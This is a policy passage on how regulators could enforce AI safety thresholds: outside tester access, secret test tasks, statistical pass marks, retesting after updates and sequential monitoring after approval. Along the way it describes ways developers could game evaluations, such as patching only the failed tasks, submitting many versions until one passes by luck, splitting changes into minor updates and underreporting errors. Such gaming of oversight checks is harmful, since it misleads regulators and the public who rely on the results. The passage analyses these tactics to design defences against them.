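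### Enforcing the pass mark

An outside tester needs access that the developer can't withdraw after a bad result. The Oxford initiative's *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) calls for thresholds that outsiders can verify and governments can enforce, and warns that companies may underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a limit. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes a pilot in which four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, assess its systems from within. The pilot has procedures for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. The four organisations get much better access than an ordinary customer, but only by agreement with the company, so a regulator would need a legal right to enter and to publish.

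Secret test tasks stay useful only if the regulator limits what it reveals. A developer that learns which of 1,000 tasks its agent failed can correct the agent's behavior on those tasks without fixing the general weakness. This is much harder if the regulator reveals only whether the agent passed the test. The regulator could generate the tasks with a program and keep the settings secret, since 30,000 tasks are too many to write by hand for each test.

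A developer can also submit many versions and keep one that passes by luck. If 20 versions are exactly at the limit and each takes a fresh test with a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Requiring 60,000 clean payments from each version instead of 30,000 brings that chance back to about 5%.

When a system is updated, someone must decide how much of the evidence from earlier tests still counts. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* shows that developers' safety policies specify when to repeat evaluations, for example before and after deployment. Fully testing the payments agent after each weekly update would take about 1.6 million payments a year, which may be feasible in simulation. The town's shuttle would need 12,000 clean hours for each test, so its maker could not update it weekly.

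A strict rule on retesting can also keep a dangerous version in service. If the maker discovers that the shuttle ignores wheelchairs, the town should not have to wait a year for the repair. The town could suspend the service, or allow the repaired version to run at a lower speed with a safety driver during the new test. The rule also needs to limit the combined effect of small updates, or a maker could replace most of a policy's behaviour through 50 changes, each too minor to trigger a test.

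Incident reports let the regulator keep testing after approval. *Learning to be safe, in finite time* (2020) presents a sequential test that almost surely rejects every unsafe machine eventually, while limiting the chance of rejecting one that is safe by some margin. For the payments agent, a regulator could withdraw approval once the agent's record is 20 times as likely at double the permitted error rate as at the permitted rate. An agent at or below the permitted rate would then have at most a 5% chance of ever losing its approval. An agent at double that rate would lose it after about 85,000 payments and 17 errors on average.

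That calculation assumes that the company reports every error. If it reports only half of them, an agent with double the permitted rate will appear to be exactly at the limit and will probably keep its approval indefinitely. So the regulator needs its own count, which it could get by checking 50,000 payments chosen at random. Such an agent would have made about ten errors among them, and the regulator could see how many of those the company had reported.
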